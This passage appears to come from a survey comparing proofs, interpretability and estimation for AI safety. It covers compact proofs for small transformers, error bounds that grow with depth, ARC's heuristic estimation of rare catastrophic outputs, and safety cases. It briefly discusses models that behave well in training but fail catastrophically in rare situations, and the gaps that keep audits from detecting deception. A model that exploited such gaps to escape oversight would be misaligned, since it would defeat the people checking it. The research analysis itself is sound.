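A direct way to investigate the contrast is to try to prove something about a model using a successful interpretation of it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

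The specification is complete, because each of the $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, has one right answer. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. With eight numbers instead of four, there would be about 280 trillion inputs, so this kind of proof soon becomes impossible. A compact proof uses an understanding of the network to reach a similar conclusion with less computation.

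The networks turned out to work in a simple way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step of one, and then copies the number it attends to. This suggests a shorter proof:

1. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result, so the proof can assume the worst order in every case.
2. Attention takes a weighted average. If the network gets 40 as the largest of 12, 12, 40 and 25, and also of 7, 7, 40 and 25, then it gets 40 for 12, 7, 40 and 25 as well. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.
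3. The number of remaining cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of its fourth power. To save more, the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst of them.
4. It can also replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, in which a score depends only on the size of the number attended to, and put a limit on everything left over.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of such proofs. These are some of their averages, with the operations rounded to the nearest power of two:

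| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Step 3 added | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Main patterns only, with a careful limit on the rest | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Main patterns only, with a standard limit on the rest | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Understanding the model lets the second proof use about four million times fewer operations than the first while losing less than five percentage points of accuracy. The later proofs lose far more accuracy for a much smaller reduction in operations.

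The last two rows use the same simplification of the network but different bounds on what it leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Suppose a score contains 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for all of them being the same, which gives a total of 10.

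The attention scores show the same effect on real weights. Their main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so the explanation leaves out very little. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The proof therefore established nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate. If so, better interpretability would not remove the obstacle, because there would be no short explanation to find.

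### Later compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams about how trained networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy bound from either team's account. They found structure that both teams had missed and used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, three times faster than by trying every input.

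This is a good argument for the method even though the saving is small. An explanation can persuade experts and still omit something the network depends on, and attempting a proof can reveal the omission. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is. The result for the other 55% of the networks is harder to interpret, because the explanation could be wrong for them, or it could be right but leave too much noise.

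A related paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), studied a network that adds numbers on a cycle, like the hours on a clock. It found that the network's ReLUs approximate an integral, and used this to bound the network's error much faster than checking every input would. All of these proofs required people to work out an argument by hand for each task, which is impractical for a language model.

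*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate that step. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one set of features. The proof compares the model's real activations with the crosscoder's version of them, layer by layer. If the error after one layer is at most $e$, and the next layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most $K$, the new error is at most

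$$K e + t$$

where $t$ is the error that the crosscoder adds in that layer. Part of $t$ comes from features that act on the same neuron, since the proof treats each feature as if it acted alone. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60% at almost no cost in accuracy.

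The resulting bound is informative within one feed-forward layer but rules out nothing for the whole model. The formula suggests that this is because each layer can multiply the error by $K$. If $K$ is 2 in each of twelve layers, an initial error of 0.01 becomes about 41, even if the crosscoder adds no further error.

### Computational hardness and size

The first possible explanation for the contrast is that exact verification is NP-complete. The table above shows how demanding exact verification is for a single attention head. But worst-case hardness does not determine which networks are hard to verify in practice, and size is a poor guide. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, including robustness to changes in a few pixels, but settled only 123 of 200 properties of the much smaller vision transformers.

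Calibration avoids the problem because researchers measure it on a sample. On a larger model, the time for a 10,000-question test grows only in proportion to the time the model needs for one answer. Interpretability researchers likewise study the prompts they choose. The hardness result applies to claims about every input in a region, so it matters mainly when researchers require a proof.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

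Looser bounds in deeper networks explain more of why proofs did not reach large models. In the crosscoder proof, the bound is informative for one layer but not for all the layers together. The model, the kind of claim and the method are the same in both cases, so the proof is a clean test of the effect of depth.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a similar pattern for local guarantees. It used neural network verifiers to compute sound bounds on the difference between one layer's activations and an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, over a region that contains paraphrases of a sentence. This worked layer by layer for GPT-2 and for Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times as large. Training the GPT-2 autoencoder with the bound as part of the loss reduced the bound at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest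 for every input in the region.

Certifying the whole model requires showing that every possible output of one layer falls inside the region certified for the next. The certified region at layer 6 of GPT-2 was about five times too small. The study proposes tightening the bounds, enlarging the regions or retraining the model, but nobody has yet linked the layers' certificates into a proof for the whole model.

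Circuit tracing avoids this accumulation by correcting the replacement network's errors separately for each prompt. Researchers run the original model, measure how far the replacement network is off at every layer, and add the difference back, so the errors from one layer do not reach the next. The corrections are valid only for that prompt, so a verifier cannot use them in a proof about a region of inputs.

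LipNeXt, the image classifier with two billion parameters, shows that depth alone is not an obstacle. Its special architecture keeps $K$ at 1 throughout, so errors do not grow.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Proofs stay with small networks even when the property to be proved is fully specified, so a missing specification cannot explain the limit. Finding the largest of four numbers is a perfectly specified task, yet the bounds still became loose on a transformer with 8,300 weights. Local robustness is equally easy to define for a model of any size.

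The need for a precisely defined property explains why the proofs that succeed have so little to do with the worries in ARCHES. BEAVER, a verifier that explores a language model's possible answers to one prompt, can handle a model with four billion parameters, but its users still need a property that a program can recognize, such as revealing an email address. Checking for deception might be computationally feasible, but there would be no precise property to check. The dispute over world models and definitions of harm in the guaranteed safe AI literature is about the same difficulty in specifying what to prove.

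Interpretability can begin without a specification. Researchers can look through the millions of features an autoencoder finds, notice one that seems to concern biological weapons, and only then decide that it matters. This is an advantage in a field where nobody knows in advance what to look for, but it also means the search is never complete. The autoencoder may have no feature for a dangerous property, and the auditor would have no way to tell that it is missing.

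### Partial explanations and complete ones

An interpretability paper can succeed with a satisfying account of only a quarter of the prompts, while a safety proof must cover every case to prove the property. The size of the largest network that interpretability researchers understand completely would indicate how much of the gap in scale between interpretability and proofs comes from this difference.

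The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has tried to answer this. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. Some read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained only if someone can estimate its accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples, and the explanation accounts for as much as training had to select.

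The smallest network in the group reads two numbers, $a$ and then $b$, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. In a version that ARC built by hand, the two hidden neurons end up with the values

$$\text{ReLU}(b - a) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, or $b - a$, and the score for the second position is $a - b$. The smaller number always gets the higher score, so this network makes no mistakes. The trained version has ten parameters and does nearly the same, but in some regions its weights on $a$ and $b$ differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated that the trained network should err about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate.

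ARC believes it more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters. The one after that has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other eleven have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC used these ideas to build a more accurate network by hand, but it could not explain the accuracy of the trained one.

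The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 13,000 parameters each, and three verifiers settled all 186 of their test properties in 2026. A verifier needs to establish only one property at a time, whereas ARC wants to account for the network's overall performance. Even so, interpretability would look less advanced than verification if it had to give complete accounts.

Researchers who accept a weaker claim than proof can provide guarantees for models of any size. Randomized smoothing and the sampling certificates for language models need only the model's outputs. They give up certainty that the sample is representative or that untested inputs will behave the same way, but they work regardless of how many layers the model has or whether anyone understands them. The standard of proof is therefore the best single explanation for why interpretability and calibration reached large models and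 proofs did not. That standard is so hard to meet mainly because errors grow from layer to layer.

A proof can partly succeed. A proof that a network is at least 61% accurate is still correct if its actual accuracy is 99.92%. But a partial bound loses its value more quickly than a partial explanation, because a bound that allows almost any behaviour is useless, while an engineer can use one well-understood circuit to repair a fault.

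### Money and demand

Ladner and colleagues report that the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition came from universities, a French public research institute and one unaffiliated developer. No company that develops large language models took part. The organizers published their evaluation software partly because running every tool on rented machines had become expensive. In interpretability, by contrast, Anthropic studies its own commercial models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released sparse autoencoders.

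Companies have good reasons to prefer interpretability and calibration to proofs. An explanation can help them debug a model they already sell, and customers notice when a model is confidently wrong. A robustness certificate usually requires a different network that is less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a language model, the certificate would cover changes to word vectors, which customers do not make.

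More money would probably produce more results, but there is evidence that money alone would not have closed the gap. Salman and colleagues could not make the triangle relaxation tight enough even with 1,000 processor nodes. Two people built Vibecheck in two months, which suggests that a shortage of staff is no longer the main obstacle to building a strong verifier. But Vibecheck still settled only the kinds of question that its rivals could.

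A proper test of this explanation would require a leading company to design a large language model from the start so that a verifier can handle it. Nobody has tried this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends research in that direction. LipNeXt suggests that designing for verification could work for some properties of image classifiers, but only if the company is willing to accept lower accuracy.

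### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC's programme of heuristic arguments gives up certainty, which may be what prevents proofs from scaling, but still bases its arguments on the network's weights. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated unless someone has found a reason why they are related. In the example with 1,000 errors of 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10, whereas a heuristic argument gives an estimate of about 0.3. The estimate can be wrong if the errors' signs are related, and researchers revise it if they discover that they are.

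ARC's main concern is a model that behaves well throughout training but would cause a catastrophe in some rare situation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* expresses the quantity of interest as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output on an input $x$ from a distribution $D$, and $C$ detects catastrophes. If one input in a billion leads to catastrophe, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An estimate from the weights might not. This approach also needs a specification, because someone has to build the detector $C$.

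The estimates work by passing a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of passing examples. Take the small network from the earlier sections:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Now suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum entering each ReLU then has variance 2, and each ReLU's average output is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.564. The average of $y$ is therefore about 1.128, and calculating it doesn't require running the network. Estimating it by sampling would take about 14,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

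Suppose another neuron computes ReLU($y - 2$). Its average output depends on the whole distribution of $y$, not just the mean. Approximating $y$ by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives an estimate of 0.15. The true value is 0.20, because large values of $y$ are more common than in the normal distribution. Keeping track of this lopsidedness and finer details of the distribution can improve the estimate. Mathematicians describe these features with quantities called cumulants, and ARC calls the method cumulant propagation.

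ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents the latest results, from May 2026, on estimating the average output of ordinary feed-forward networks with random weights. In theory, if the number of layers stays fixed, ARC's best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports an advantage of more than a hundredfold in some cases.

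The results for rare events matter more for safety. Drawing $N$ samples tells us almost nothing about events with a probability far below $1/N$. With a similar number of operations, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with an error below 30%.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method was often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized it for the hardware. It also handles depth less well than sampling does, so the problem that limits proofs still affects heuristic arguments to some extent.

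The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. In a random network, the details that the method ignores are small. Training can make particular details important, and the method would then need a way to identify which ones to follow. ARC hopes to supply this as "advice" that a second algorithm updates at each step of training, but it has not yet shown how. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, ARC would consider just matching random sampling a major breakthrough. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and expects it to grow quickly.

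ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internal workings beat plain sampling. The team then moved to simpler, random networks to develop the theory. It now works from a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that for anything sampling can estimate, some method based on the network's structure does at least as well with the same computation, given suitable advice.

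Even if ARC succeeds, a heuristic estimate would provide less than Critch and Krueger wanted from a proof. The good results are averages over many random networks, but a developer wants to know about one trained network. If training produced a dangerous behaviour that depends on details the method ignores, the estimate would be too low, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake. The programme is still the most serious attempt to find a method between sampling a model's behaviour and proving a claim about all of it. It is also relevant to Direction 5, because it studies how good an estimate a reasoner can make with limited computation.

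### Safety cases

Companies that have to justify releasing a model rely on written arguments supported by tests. One such argument is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace and car making, later adopted it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute adopted them as a research agenda in 2024.

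A safety case for a language model might claim that the model cannot significantly help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model fails at finding new vulnerabilities and at writing working attack code. Each smaller claim would rest on test results and on the assumption that the testers brought out the model's full ability. The company can then see that the argument fails if a better prompt doubles the model's score.

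A safety case comes close to meeting half of what ARCHES called for, because it can make its key assumptions explicit without any mathematics. But the steps from evidence to claim rest on expert judgement, and the evidence usually comes from tests, which Critch and Krueger did not want to rely on alone.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not enough of the method's substance. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found no dangerous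 behaviour.

They also criticize how some of the arguments are built. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal gives training a separate safety case, although decisions made in training affect every later stage. They warn that without an analysis of hazards from the start, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

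The proposal would make developers consider risks earlier, for example by changing the training data to limit what a model learns about biological weapons, but it would not supply the missing theory. An engine designer can use physics to predict what a thicker blade will do, while an AI developer often has to train and test the model to find out what a change in the data does. Evidence gathered over a language model's whole life would therefore still consist largely of tests, though developers would run more of them, and sooner.
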